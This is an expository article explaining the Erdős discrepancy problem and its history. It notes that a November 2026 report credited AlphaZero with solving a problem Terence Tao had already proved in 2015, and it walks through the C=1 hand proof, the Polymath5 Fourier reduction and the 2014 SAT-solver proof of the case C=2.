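# The November 2026 reports that AlphaZero solved the Erdős discrepancy problem

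## The reports of November 2026 and the problem they name

In November 2026 the Catalan news site El Món published an article in Catalan, with a Spanish version, reporting that AlphaZero had solved the Erdős discrepancy problem. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed the problem, which concerns infinite sequences of +1s and −1s, around 1932. AlphaZero is a program from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, that learns board games by playing against itself. According to El Món, a DeepMind team reconfigured the program to treat the sequence as a board, and it then solved the problem, which people had failed to do in eight decades. The site belongs to Editora Singular Digital 2GR, a publisher in Terrassa, and had about a million unique browsers in December 2025, according to OJD Interactiva's audit, *Acta de control ELMON.CAT* (2025).

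The problem was already solved. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, proved Erdős's conjecture in September 2015 and published the proof in the journal *Discrete Analysis* as *The Erdős discrepancy problem* (2016). The press covered the proof at once, and Scientific American's *Math Whiz Solves a Master's Riddle* reprinted a *Nature* story of 25 September 2015. *Tao's resolution of the Erdős discrepancy problem* (Soundararajan, 2018) gave mathematicians a simplified account of the ideas. The problem is number 67 in an online database of Erdős's problems, and Google DeepMind states it formally, marks it as true and credits Tao on its page *Erdős Problem 67*.

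### Sequences, steps and sums

A sign sequence is a sequence x(1), x(2), x(3), ... in which every term is +1 or −1. Choose a positive whole number d, the step, and a length n. The numbers d, 2d, 3d, ..., nd then form a homogeneous arithmetic progression. "Homogeneous" means that the progression starts at its own step: 3, 6, 9, 12 qualifies, but 1, 4, 7, 10 does not, although its members are also three apart. The sum of the sequence along the progression is

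x(d) + x(2d) + ... + x(nd),

which is just the number of +1s at those positions minus the number of −1s. The discrepancy of the sequence is the largest absolute value of any such sum, over all steps and all lengths. If there is no largest value, the discrepancy is infinite. A sequence has discrepancy at most C if none of these sums exceeds C in absolute value. The Erdős discrepancy problem is the question whether every infinite sign sequence has infinite discrepancy.

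The simplest sequence to test has +1 everywhere. Its sum along any step is n after n terms, so it passes every bound.

The alternating sequence + − + − + − ... looks much better. At step 1, its running sums alternate between 1 and 0. But at step 2, the sum includes only x(2), x(4), x(6), ..., which are all −1, so after n terms it is −n.

One can try to repair this with a repeating pattern of four, + − − + + − − + ..., which keeps the sums within 1 at steps 1 and 2 but fails at step 4, where every term is +1. Any sign sequence that repeats with period q fails in the same way, because the terms x(q), x(2q), x(3q), ... are all equal and their sums grow without limit. A sequence of finite discrepancy, if one existed, could not be periodic.

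The restriction to homogeneous progressions makes the problem hard. If progressions may start anywhere, there are many more sums to choose from, and a large one is easier to find. Klaus Roth proved in 1964 that, in this easier version, some progression among the numbers from 1 to n always has an imbalance that grows at least as fast as n^(1/4)/20 (cited in Konev and Lisitsa, 2014, *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties*). Before Tao, nobody had a comparable result for arbitrary sequences in the homogeneous version.

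### The theorem and its negation

Tao's theorem, for sign sequences, is this:

For every infinite sign sequence x and every number C, there are positive whole numbers n and d such that |x(d) + x(2d) + ... + x(nd)| > C.

Some authors write "at least C" instead of "greater than C". Since C may be any number, it makes no difference.

The order of the quantifiers matters. The sequence and C come first, and the step d may depend on both, so raising C may require a new step as well as a longer progression. Tao gives a counterexample to the stronger claim that every sign sequence has a single step along which the sums grow without bound. It starts with x(1) = +1. Then, for D = 1, 2, 3, ... in turn, the first D! terms (D! is the product 1 × 2 × ... × D) are followed by D further copies of that block, with all signs reversed in the first copy, unchanged in the second, reversed in the third, and so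 on.

The first 24 terms of this sequence match the pattern + − − + that failed at step 4, and their sum along step 4 is 6. The next 24 terms repeat the first 24 with every sign reversed, which brings the sum back to 0. Something similar happens at every step d. If D is an odd number larger than d, the first (D+1)! terms consist of D+1 copies of a block with alternating signs, and the block's length is a multiple of d. The number of copies is even, so they cancel exactly along step d, as do all later stretches of the same length. Each step therefore has its own finite bound. Tao's theorem rules out a single bound for all steps, and in this sequence the bounds for different steps grow without limit.

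The slip is easy to make. The blog post *Frogs and Lily Pads and Discrepancy* (2015), which retells the problem as a story about a frog, originally stated the condition with d fixed before C. The authors changed the wording after a reader pointed to Tao's example.

The negation of the theorem reads as follows:

There is an infinite sequence x of +1s and −1s, and a number C, such that |x(d) + x(2d) + ... + x(nd)| ≤ C for all positive whole numbers n and d.

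Proving the negation would require a single infinite sequence and a proof that every sum along it, whatever its length or step, stays within the range from −C to C. El Món describes the challenge similarly, as finding a way to keep the result from ever becoming too large. Tao proved that no such sequence exists.

### What a long finite sequence can settle

*A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture* (Konev and Lisitsa, 2014) reports a sequence of 1,160 terms with discrepancy 2 and one of 13,000 terms with discrepancy 3. No finite sequence with small sums, however long, can refute the theorem, because the theorem is about infinite sequences. Any infinite continuation of the 1,160 terms has a sum beyond 2 later. Long sequences like these aren't evidence for the theorem either. If anything, they point the other way, since they show how long the sums can stay small.

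A finite calculation can still settle the question for a particular bound C if it covers every sign sequence of some length N. If none of these sequences has discrepancy at most C, then no infinite sequence does either, because its first N terms would also have discrepancy at most C. This rules out C and every smaller bound, but not C + 1.

The converse also holds, by an argument that *Frogs and Lily Pads and Discrepancy* credits to a lemma of the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig. Suppose that for some C there are sign sequences of every length with discrepancy at most C. Cutting terms off the end of such a sequence leaves another one, so together they form an infinite tree in which each sequence has at most two continuations, one by +1 and one by −1. Infinitely many of these sequences must begin with the same first term. Choose that term, then choose a second term so that infinitely many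 sequences begin with the chosen pair, and continue in the same way. This produces an infinite sign sequence of discrepancy at most C, which Tao's theorem rules out. So for every C there is a length N at which every sign sequence has a sum greater than C.

So each bound has a longest sequence. For C = 1 it has 11 terms and for C = 2 it has 1,160. For C = 3 nobody had found the maximum when Tao wrote, but he cites a sequence of 130,000 terms. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers launched Polymath5, an open online collaboration that worked on the problem from 2010. He thought these lengths were one reason the problem was hard. In *Erdős and Arithmetic Progressions* (2015) he observes that a proof has to show that the discrepancy goes to infinity with the length of the sequence, but must not also show that every sequence of length 1,000 has discrepancy at least 3, since that is false.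 Any argument that makes the sums grow at a reasonable speed is therefore wrong, which excludes most of the arguments one would try first.

### The case C = 1 by hand

The smallest case can be solved without a computer. *A Magical Answer to an 80-Year-Old Puzzle* (Quanta Magazine, 2015) presents it as a puzzle by the mathematics popularizer James Grime. A prisoner stands in a tunnel with a precipice two paces to the left and a pit of vipers two paces to the right, and must write down a list of left and right steps in advance. The captor then chooses a number d and makes the prisoner take only every d-th step on the list. The prisoner survives if the list, read as a sequence of signs, has discrepancy 1, and the puzzle is to find how long such a list can be.

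Suppose that all sums stay between −1 and +1. For any step d, the sum x(d) + x(2d) can only be −2, 0 or 2, so it has to be 0. This gives a doubling rule:

x(2d) = −x(d).

A sum of an even number of signs is even, and the only even number from −1 to 1 is 0, so the sum along step d is 0 after two terms, four terms, six terms and so on. Subtracting each of these sums from the next shows that the third term cancels the fourth, the fifth cancels the sixth, and so on along every progression.

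Now let x(1) = +1. Nothing is lost by this, because reversing every sign in a sequence leaves the absolute values of its sums unchanged. The two rules then fix the next nine terms, though not quite in order:

| Term | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x(2) | −1 | doubling, from x(1) |
| x(4) | +1 | doubling, from x(2) |
| x(3) | −1 | cancels x(4) at step 1 |
| x(6) | +1 | doubling, from x(3) |
| x(5) | −1 | cancels x(6) at step 1 |
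| x(8) | −1 | doubling, from x(4) |
| x(7) | +1 | cancels x(8) at step 1 |
| x(10) | +1 | doubling, from x(5) |
| x(9) | −1 | cancels x(10) at step 1 |

Choosing + as the first term therefore forces the next nine, and the first ten terms are + − − + − + + − − +.

The rules contradict each other at the twelfth term. The doubling rule gives x(12) = −x(6) = −1, but the third and fourth terms of the progression 3, 6, 9, 12 must also cancel, which gives x(12) = −x(9) = +1. Neither sign satisfies both rules, and either choice is fatal in Grime's tunnel. If x(12) = −1, the sum along step 3 is −1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −2. If x(12) = +1, the sum x(6) + x(12) along step 6 is 2.

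Eleven terms are possible, however. The number 11 lies only on the progressions with steps 1 and 11, and the first ten terms add up to 0, so x(11) may have either sign. The first ten terms in the table also keep every sum between −1 and 1. At step 1 the running sums are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. At step 2 they are −1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and at step 3 they are −1, 0, −1. Steps 4 and 5 have two terms each, which cancel, and the longer steps have only one. Exactly four sign sequences of length 11 therefore have discrepancy 1, counting those that start with −1, and none of length 12 do.

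The argument does not extend to C = 2. The sum of an even number of terms can then be −2, 0 or 2, so terms no longer have to cancel in pairs, and the earlier terms no longer determine most of the later ones.

### Completely multiplicative functions

One class of sequences will matter for everything that follows. A function f on the positive whole numbers is completely multiplicative if

f(mn) = f(m)f(n) for all m and n.

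The values at the primes then determine all the others, because every number greater than 1 is a product of primes. For example, f(12) = f(2)f(2)f(3), and if the values are signs, this equals f(3), because f(2)f(2) = +1. In a completely multiplicative sign sequence, the value at 1 is always +1, and the sign at each prime can be chosen freely. A well-known example is the Liouville function, which is −1 at every prime. It is therefore +1 at numbers with an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, and −1 at the rest.

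These sequences are natural candidates for small discrepancy, because all their steps behave alike. Along step d,

f(d) + f(2d) + ... + f(nd) = f(d) × (f(1) + f(2) + ... + f(n)),

and f(d) is +1 or −1. The sum along any step thus has the same absolute value as the sum of the first n terms. As Quanta Magazine explains it, every sequence the captor can pick out is either the original list or its mirror image, so a list that is safe at step 1 is safe at every step. For a completely multiplicative sign sequence the discrepancy is just the largest absolute value of its ordinary partial sums. The Liouville function, for instance, begins + − − + − + − −, and its partial sum is already −2 at the eighth term.

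Requiring complete multiplicativity leaves fewer sequences to choose from. It excludes the sequence in the table, which has x(9) = −1 while x(3)x(3) = +1. Konev and Lisitsa found that the longest completely multiplicative sequence of discrepancy 1 has nine terms, + − − + − + + − +, and that it is unique. The tenth term would have to be f(2)f(5) = +1, which would bring the partial sum to 2.

For infinite sequences, the question in this special case is whether the partial sums of a completely multiplicative sign sequence can stay bounded. Erdős asked this too, and before Tao's proof, Gowers listed both this question and the general problem as open. The editors of *Discrete Analysis* called even this case surprisingly hard in their introduction to Tao's paper.

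## 1932 to 2010: near-counterexamples and the Polymath5 reduction

### The date and the prize

In November 1957 Erdős gave an informal lecture on open questions at a symposium in Windsor, Ontario, and published the list as *Some Unsolved Problems*. Problem 9 begins "Twenty-five years ago, I conjectured" and then states the problem as mathematicians state it now. Subtracting twenty-five years gives 1932, but twenty-five is a round number and his later papers mention only the early 1930s, so the date can't be fixed more precisely than "around 1932".

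Erdős (1982), in *Some of My Favourite Problems Which Recently Have Been Solved*, recalled making the conjecture under the influence of van der Waerden's theorem, then new, and added that the conjecture "has never been seriously attacked". The Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden had published a proof in 1928 that however the whole numbers are divided into two classes, at least one class contains arithmetic progressions of every finite length. A sign sequence is such a division, and Erdős asked how evenly it can split each homogeneous progression.

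Erdős made a small slip in his 1957 text when he wrote that the conjecture clearly implies unbounded partial sums for every "multiplicative" sign sequence. In today's usage, a multiplicative function needs to satisfy f(mn) = f(m)f(n) only when m and n have no common factor, and by that definition he was wrong. The alternating sequence + − + − ... is multiplicative in this sense, but its partial sums are always 0 or 1. Tao credits this counterexample to the mathematician Michael Coons. The implication does hold for completely multiplicative sequences, the term Erdős used in 1982.

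The prize is harder to document than the date. Scientific American puts it at $500 and adds that other people have paid out Erdős's prizes since his death. The American Mathematical Society's *That Time Terence Tao Won $500 From Paul Erdős* (2015) dates the offer to the 1950s, but the 1957 list mentions no prizes. Erdős's *On the Combinatorial Problems Which I Would Most Like to See Solved* (1981) does offer $500 for "each of these conjectures", but the offer appears two items below the discrepancy problem, after some questions about sums of pairs of integers, and may cover only those questions. The 1982 paper lists no prize for the discrepancy problem, although it lists $3,000 for a conjecture on the same page. The amount may well be right, but these papers don't support the 1950s date.

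There was little progress for decades. In 1997, A. R. D. Mathias published a proof of the case C = 1. Finch (2008) still listed the general question as open in *Two-Colorings of Positive Integers*, and also associated it with the number theorist N. G. Chudakov, who had asked related questions in 1956.

Finch also cites a theorem that comes very close to what Erdős asked. It concerns the sums of a sign sequence's terms at the positions α, 2α, 3α, ..., each rounded down, where α is a real number of at least 1. For almost every α, these sums eventually exceed any given C. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have total length zero on the number line. Erdős asked about whole-number values of α, for which the positions form a homogeneous progression. The whole numbers also have total length zero, so the theorem left open the possibility that every one of them was an exception.

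### Random signs

A random sequence, with each sign chosen by a coin toss, is poorly balanced. Squaring the sum of N random signs gives N terms of the form x(j)², each equal to 1, and cross terms x(i)x(j) that average to zero. The expected square is therefore N, and a typical sum has a size of about √N. More precisely, the mean absolute value is close to √(2N/π).

For N = 1,160 this is about 27 at step 1 alone, whereas the record sequence of that length stays within 2 at every step. Sequences with small discrepancy have to be highly structured. Gowers notes that random sequences are not the best possible here, although they are in many problems of this kind.

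### A character with bounded sums

The most instructive structure comes from number theory. A Dirichlet character is a periodic completely multiplicative function that is zero exactly at the numbers sharing a factor with its period. Its other values are complex numbers of absolute value 1. A character is principal if all these other values equal 1, and non-principal otherwise. The non-principal character with the shortest period has period 3 and only real values:

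+1, −1, 0, +1, −1, 0, +1, −1, 0, ...

The partial sums of this sequence, χ, are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and so on. Since χ is completely multiplicative, its sum over the first n multiples of any d is χ(d) times its nth partial sum, so the infinite sequence has discrepancy 1.

Every non-principal character behaves this way, whatever its period q. Let S be its sum over one full period, and let a be a number at which the character is neither 0 nor 1. Multiplying by a only reorders the remainders that have no factor in common with q, so S times the character's value at a equals S, which forces S = 0. The partial sums therefore repeat after each period and never exceed q in size, and the same bound holds along every step.

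The sums of a periodic sign sequence are unbounded along multiples of its period, but a character is 0 at all those positions. Although the problem doesn't allow zeros, a character of period 101 is zero at only one number in every 101, and its sums never exceed 101. Any proof of Erdős's conjecture therefore has to use the fact that every term, not just nearly every term, has absolute value 1.

Gowers explains why this was such an obstacle. Mathematicians often make a combinatorial problem tractable by ignoring that the terms are exactly ±1 and using only that they are large on average, which lets them apply the methods of analysis. The terms of χ are large in this sense, with an average absolute value of 2/3, but χ has discrepancy 1, so the most natural analytic version of the conjecture is false.

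### Filling in the zeros

The next thing to try is to replace the zeros of χ by signs. Peter Borwein, Stephen Choi and Michael Coons analysed the simplest way of doing this in a paper of 2010, though Tao traces the function further back, to the collected works of Issai Schur. Let f be the completely multiplicative function with f(3) = +1 and f(p) = χ(p) at every other prime p. To find f(n), divide n by 3 as often as possible and look at what remains. If the remaining number is one more than a multiple of 3, then f(n) = +1, and if it is one less, then f(n) = −1. The first 13 terms are

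+ − + + − − + − + + − + +

and their sum is 3. Sorting the numbers by how often 3 divides them shows where the 3 comes from.

| Numbers up to 13 | Signs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Not divisible by 3: 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 | + − + − + − + − + | 1 |
| Divisible by 3 but not by 9: 3, 6, 12 | + − + | 1 |
| Divisible by 9: 9 | + | 1 |

The signs alternate within each row, so each row adds up to 1 or 0. In base 3, 13 is written as 111 (9 + 3 + 1), and each row of the table corresponds to one of the three digits.

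The same calculation works for any n. The numbers up to n that are divisible by 3 exactly b times have the form 3^b × m, where m is at most n/3^b and is not a multiple of 3. Their signs, χ(m), add up to 1 if n/3^b, rounded down, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, and to 0 otherwise. That remainder is the digit in the 3^b place when n is written in base 3, so the first n terms of f add up to the number of 1s among n's base-3 digits.

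So the sums are unbounded and f is not a counterexample, but the sums grow slowly. The sum at n is at most the number of base-3 digits of n, which is at most log₃ n + 1. It first reaches k at n = (3^k − 1)/2, which is written as k ones in base 3. This is 13 for k = 3, 29,524 for k = 10 and 1,743,392,200 for k = 20, so each further unit of discrepancy takes a sequence about three times as long. A random sequence of signs of that last length would typically have a sum of about 42,000 in absolute value.

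Roth's theorem rules out such slow growth when progressions may start anywhere, and Finch records that the smallest achievable discrepancy in that case is of order N^(1/4). In his 1981 paper, Erdős asked whether the sums along homogeneous progressions up to N must reach some fixed multiple of log N, and observed that no faster-growing bound could hold.

Changing f(3) to −1 improves the example a little. The 1s in alternate positions of the base-3 expansion then count with opposite signs, which cuts the largest sums roughly in half. The modified sequence begins + − − + − + + − +, and these nine terms are the longest completely multiplicative sequence of discrepancy 1.

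The character of period 5 that runs +, −, −, +, 0 can have its zeros filled in the same way, with the value +1 at 5. By the same argument, the sum up to n is the number of 1s minus the number of 3s in n written in base 5. The sum is 3 at n = 31, which is 111 in base 5, and −3 at n = 93, which is 333. The sums are unbounded in both directions, but the average of the first n partial sums stays bounded because positive and negative sums cancel. Tao points out that this happens for prime periods that are one more than a multiple of 4. A proof that averages over partial sums must therefore prevent this cancellation, for instance by squaring the sums first.

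### Polymath5

Gowers was the first to organise a sustained attack on the problem. An earlier Polymath project, in which mathematicians collaborated publicly online, had found a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a central result in combinatorics. On the last day of 2009 the combinatorialist Gil Kalai posted Gowers's proposal for another project on the Polymath blog. According to Kalai (2009), in *Proposal (Tim Gowers): Erdos' Discrepancy Problem*, Gowers was running four polls on his own blog to help choose between three candidates. The discrepancy problem was chosen for the project.

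The work took place in the comments on Gowers's blog, where anyone could contribute, and a wiki collected the observations and numerical results.

Much of the early effort was experimental. A program written for the problem found a very large number of sequences of length 1,124 with discrepancy 2, and none longer. Gowers wrote in his survey that 1,124 appeared to be the maximum but that nobody had proved it, and the maximum was later found to be 1,160.

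The patterns in these sequences were more useful than their length. If a sign sequence is completely multiplicative, its values along a geometric progression such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, ... are either all equal or strictly alternating. The long sequences of discrepancy 2 did not do this, but their values along geometric progressions were close to periodic until the pattern broke down towards the end. Gowers offers an explanation that he calls speculative. The sequences look like rounded versions of highly structured sequences of complex numbers. Following the structure too closely eventually makes a sum reach 3, but changing a few signs at numbers with few divisors can delay this. A prime lies only on the progressions whose step is 1 or the prime itself, so changing its sign affects only those two, while 720 has 30 divisors and lies on 30 progressions. But the structure is what keeps the sums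 small, and after enough of these changes too little of it remains to do so.

This picture suggested a plan to show first that the sequences of lowest discrepancy must have multiplicative structure, and then that sequences with such structure have unbounded sums.

The participants also tried approaches that did not use multiplicativity. The computer scientist Moses Charikar proposed looking for a single inequality that would prove the conjecture. This requires non-negative weights c(m,d) that sum to 1, and non-negative weights b(n) whose sum is infinite, such that for all real numbers x(1), x(2), x(3), ...

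Σ c(m,d) × (x(d) + x(2d) + ... + x(md))² ≥ Σ b(n) × x(n)².

If each x(n) is +1 or −1, then every x(n)² is 1 and the right side is infinite. The left side is a weighted average of squared sums along homogeneous progressions, so these sums cannot all stay below a fixed bound. If the weights b(n) have a finite total B, the same argument shows that some sum has absolute value at least √B.

The characters do not rule this out, but they restrict the weights. Inserting χ makes the left side at most 1, so the weights b(n) at all numbers not divisible by 3 sum to at most 1. The same reasoning with other characters forces the weight towards numbers with many divisors. Participants computed the best weights for finite lengths, hoping to find a pattern that would extend to infinity. But the cutoff distorted the weights near the end, which made the data hard to interpret. The computations were also slow,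 because sequences of discrepancy 2 can be so long that an inequality proving anything better than 2 needs more than 1,160 variables.

Kalai suggested a version of the problem that replaces the signs with non-zero remainders modulo a prime, hoping that algebraic methods using polynomials would apply. That did not lead to a proof either.

### The Fourier reduction

The plan based on multiplicative structure got furthest. Tao, who took part in the project, found a precise argument that reduces the problem from arbitrary sign sequences to completely multiplicative functions. The argument needs only a few lines of Fourier analysis.

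Suppose that a sign sequence x has discrepancy at most C. Fix a large number N and list the primes up to N as p₁, p₂, ..., pᵣ. Every whole number up to N is a product of powers of these primes, so its list of exponents describes it completely. For N = 10, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. The number 10 = 2 × 5 has the exponents (1, 0, 1, 0), and 9 = 3² has the exponents (0, 2, 0, 0). Write v(n) for the list that belongs to n. When one multiplies two numbers, their exponents add:

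v(jd) = v(j) + v(d).

Choose a number M much larger than N. The lists of exponents between 0 and M − 1 form an r-dimensional grid of M^r points. Each point a = (a₁, ..., aᵣ) stands for the number p₁^a₁ × ... × pᵣ^aᵣ, and F(a) is the sign of the sequence x at that number. Most of these numbers are far larger than N, but x is infinite, so it has a sign at every one of them.

On the grid, the progression d, 2d, ..., nd consists of the points v(d) + v(1), v(d) + v(2), ..., v(d) + v(n). This is the same pattern of n points for every step, moved to a different place. For each n up to N, the assumption about x therefore becomes

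|F(a + v(1)) + F(a + v(2)) + ... + F(a + v(n))| ≤ C

for every point a from which the shifted pattern stays inside the grid.

Fourier analysis works best on a grid without edges, so we make each coordinate wrap around, with 0 following M − 1. The inequality may now fail near the old edges, because part of the pattern reappears on the opposite side. But if M is large enough, only a tiny fraction of the points lie near an edge, and even there the sum cannot exceed n. The average of the squared sum over the whole grid is then at most C² + 1.

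The building blocks of Fourier analysis on this grid are waves. A wave is a function

w(a) = z₁^a₁ × z₂^a₂ × ... × zᵣ^aᵣ,

where each zᵢ is a complex number whose M-th power is 1. All its values lie on the unit circle, the set of complex numbers of absolute value 1, and it satisfies w(a + b) = w(a)w(b). Every function on the grid is a sum of waves, each multiplied by a coefficient. Write F̂(w) for the coefficient of w in F. Plancherel's identity states that the average of |F(a)|² over all points of the grid equals the sum of |F̂(w)|² over all waves.

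Since F takes only the values +1 and −1, the average of |F(a)|² is 1, so the numbers |F̂(w)|² add up to 1. They are also non-negative, so one can draw a wave at random, choosing w with probability |F̂(w)|².

The identity applies equally to the sum over the shifted pattern. Shifting a wave by v(j) multiplies it by the constant w(v(j)), so the coefficient of w in that sum is F̂(w) times w(v(1)) + ... + w(v(n)). The bound on the average square becomes

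Σ |F̂(w)|² × |w(v(1)) + w(v(2)) + ... + w(v(n))|² ≤ C² + 1,

where the sum runs over all waves. The left side is the expected value of |w(v(1)) + ... + w(v(n))|² for the randomly drawn wave.

To return to the whole numbers, put g(n) = w(v(n)). Exponents add when numbers multiply, and waves turn addition into multiplication, so g(mn) = g(m)g(n). Each wave is thus a completely multiplicative function, with the value zᵢ at the prime pᵢ, and one can set g(p) = 1 at the primes beyond N. The random wave has become a random completely multiplicative function g with values on the unit circle. Writing E for the expected value, it satisfies

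E|g(1) + g(2) + ... + g(n)|² ≤ C² + 1

for every n up to N.

The function g still depends on N, but the bound does not. Choosing a completely multiplicative function means choosing one point on the unit circle for each prime. The space of all such choices is compact, so one can take a limit as N grows, much as Kőnig's lemma turns arbitrarily long finite sequences into an infinite one. The limit is a single random function whose sums are bounded in mean square for every n.

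For example, if x is completely multiplicative and M is even, then F is a single wave, so all the probability falls on that wave and g is x.

Tao explains that the argument breaks down if one starts instead from the character χ. Since χ is zero at multiples of 3, only the grid points whose exponent of 3 is 0 contribute. These make up a fraction 1/M of the grid, so the squared coefficients add up to 1/M instead of 1. Multiplying them by M gives probabilities, but it also multiplies the small errors at the edges by M. The rescaled probabilities describe a random function that agrees with χ at every prime except 3, where its value z is a random M-th root of 1. Its sum up to 13 is 1 + z + z², whose absolute value squared has expected value 3 because the cross terms average to zero. In general, the expected square is the number of 1s in n written in base 3, as long as n has at most M digits. This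 is unbounded in the limit, so the example that had blocked the simplest analytic approach is not an obstacle here.

### What remained to be proved

After the reduction, Erdős's conjecture would follow from this statement:

For every random completely multiplicative function g with values on the unit circle, E|g(1) + g(2) + ... + g(n)|² is unbounded as n varies.

This is more than Erdős had asked about completely multiplicative sequences. The values may now be complex. Showing that each function has large partial sums somewhere would also not be enough, because different functions might have their large sums at different n, leaving most of the sums small at any given n.

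Polymath5 preferred a version without randomness. If the expected squares are at most B for every n, then the expected value of their average over n = 1, ..., N is also at most B. At least one of the functions in the random draw must then have an average of at most B. Writing s(n) for the sum of the first n terms of a function, it would therefore suffice to find a bound ω(N) that goes to infinity with N, such that

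(|s(1)|² + |s(2)|² + ... + |s(N)|²) / N ≥ ω(N)

for every completely multiplicative function with values on the unit circle. The squares prevent the cancellation that occurs in the example with period 5. But the bound has to hold for all these functions at once, and for typical partial sums, not just the largest ones.

Gowers was not convinced that this meant the multiplicative problem was probably just as hard as the original, because completely multiplicative functions have so much more structure than arbitrary sequences. He acknowledged, however, that one could draw that pessimistic conclusion.

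The project settled the reduced problem for real-valued functions that closely resemble a real Dirichlet character, extending the base-3 calculation to show that their sums are unbounded. Nobody in 2010 had a comparable method for functions that resemble no character at all. Activity faded after that year. Kalai (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem has been solved by Terence Tao*, mentions only a few further posts in 2012 and attributes the eventual solution to observations from the project combined with recent developments in analytic number theory.

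## 2014: a computer proof of the case C = 2

When Polymath5 wound down, even the case C = 2 was open. According to the project's wiki, a clever computer search through all the possibilities was unlikely to settle it. There are 2^1161 sign sequences of length 1,161, a number with 350 digits.

In February 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, settled the case C = 2 on an ordinary desktop computer. They translated the question into a logical formula in true/false variables and gave it to an existing SAT solver, a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a formula true.

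### From sums to clauses

A SAT solver reads its formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is one or more conditions joined by "or", and each condition is a variable or its negation. The solver looks for values of the variables that make every clause true. For each term x(i) of the sequence, Konev and Lisitsa use a variable p(i) that is true if x(i) = +1 and false if x(i) = −1.

Clauses have no operation for addition, so extra variables keep track of the sums. In the first version, these variables describe a machine with five states, one for each permitted sum from −2 to 2. A +1 moves the machine up one state and a −1 moves it down. If a +1 arrives when the machine is in state 2, or a −1 when it is in state −2, a variable B becomes true, and the formula requires B to be false. Each step d has its own copy of the machine, but all the copies read the same variables p(i).

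At the suggestion of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, Konev and Lisitsa later switched to a more compact encoding that counts the +1s. For a single progression, the variable s(j,k) is true exactly when at least k of the first j terms are +1. If m of these terms are +1, their sum is m − (j − m) = 2m − j. Keeping the sum between −2 and 2 therefore means keeping m between (j − 2)/2 and (j + 2)/2. One or two of the first three terms must be +1, for example, and two or three of the first five. The counts follow a simple rule:

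s(j,k) is true exactly when s(j−1,k) is true, or s(j−1,k−1) and p(j) are both true.

For the first five terms at step 1, this rule and the bounds produce 26 clauses. Four of them are enough to show how the encoding works:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s(2,1) or p(3) | If neither of the first two terms is +1, the third must be, or the sum would be −3. |
| not s(2,2) or not p(3) | If the first two terms are both +1, the third must be −1. |
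| not s(2,1) or s(1,1) or p(2) | If one of the first two terms is +1, it is the first or the second. |
| not s(1,1) or p(1) | If the count after one term is 1, that term is +1. |

The full formula contains a set of such clauses for every step whose progression has at least three terms, since shorter progressions cannot have a sum beyond 2. For a sequence of length 1,161, these are steps 1 to 387. Konev and Lisitsa also fixed one sign in advance, as in the hand proof for C = 1. They chose x(60) = +1 because 60 has many divisors and so appears in many progressions. The complete formula for length 1,161 has 11,847 variables and 41,970 clauses.

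### Lengths 1,160 and 1,161

For length 1,160, a solver named Treengeling found suitable values in about 430 seconds. The values of p(1) to p(1160) give a sequence of discrepancy 2, which anyone can check with a few lines of code. For length 1,161, the solver reported that no values work. The longest sign sequence of discrepancy 2 therefore has 1,160 terms, and every infinite sign sequence has discrepancy greater than 2.

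The negative answer needs more support than the positive one, because an error in the solver could make it miss a solution. Konev and Lisitsa therefore ran a second solver, Glucose, which also writes a certificate. The certificate is a long list of clauses, each of which follows from the original formula and the clauses before it, and it ends with the empty clause, which no values can satisfy.

Checking a line of the certificate is mechanical. The checker assumes that the new clause is false, then looks for clauses in which only one condition can still hold and makes that condition true. If this leads to a contradiction, the new clause follows. For example, the clauses in the table imply "p(1) or p(2) or p(3)". If all three variables were false, the first row would force s(2,1) to be true, the third row would force s(1,1) to be true, and the fourth row would force p(1) to be true, which contradicts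 the assumption that p(1) is false.

The hand proof for C = 1 needs only forced steps like these once the first sign is chosen. For C = 2, the forced steps soon run out. The solver then has to try values and record a new clause whenever an attempt fails, which makes the certificate enormous.

Glucose took about six hours to produce the first certificate, which filled about 13 gigabytes. A separate program, drup-trim, checked it in a similar time. The file was too large to put online, so Konev and Lisitsa published the formula and the commands for regenerating and checking the certificate.

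The counting method reduced the running time to about 800 seconds and the certificate to 1.88 gigabytes. Adjusting a setting that influences which variable Glucose tries next reduced the certificate further, to 1.67 gigabytes. The certificate also records which clauses the solver discarded. Removing these records shrinks it to 850 megabytes, but drup-trim then takes about five and a half hours to check it.

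### A proof that nobody can read

Konev and Lisitsa compared the size of the first certificate to that of the whole of Wikipedia, and acknowledged that one might doubt how far such a file counts as a mathematical proof. Lipton (2014), in *Practically P=NP?*, quotes Gil Kalai as unconcerned that no human can check the proof, "because we can check it with other computer approaches", and reports that Gowers was also unconcerned. Lipton also saw an advantage in using standard solvers, since readers did not have to trust a search program written specially for the problem.

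A blog post from Inria, the French national institute for computer science, rejected the description "too big for humans to check". Each line of the certificate is a tiny step of reasoning, and mathematicians don't break ordinary proofs into steps that small. To be convinced, a reader needs to understand the eight-page paper and trust the program that checks the certificate. Such programs are simple enough for people to prove correct, and researchers had already done so for several.

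This is a good answer to doubts about whether the result is true, but readers must still trust the formula, because a correct certificate for the wrong formula would prove nothing about sign sequences. The evidence that the formula is right is also strong. The program that generates it is short, Konev and Lisitsa prove that the formula matches the problem, and their two encodings gave the same limit.

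But the Inria post says a proof should also explain why a statement is true, and the certificate does not do this. Konev and Lisitsa write that they can handle, check and transform the proof, "but we cannot understand it". They did find one hint of structure, which nobody has turned into a readable argument. The contradiction at length 1,161 follows from steps 1 to 358 alone, although 387 steps have progressions long enough to matter.

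Lisitsa suggested in the University of Liverpool's *Maths problem solved but it’s impossible to check* that computer proofs for particular bounds might eventually help a person spot a pattern and prove the general case. Kalai, commenting on Lipton's post, doubted this was likely, and Tao's proof a year later did not come about this way.

### The case C = 3

The case C = 3 was much harder. Konev and Lisitsa's first formula for it, at length 13,000, had 356,048 variables and more than 4.3 million clauses, and the solver took over three days to find a sequence. At length 14,000, it had found nothing after almost 18 days. Lipton reports that the pair had initially guessed a limit of about 13,000 terms, which was too low by at least a factor of ten.

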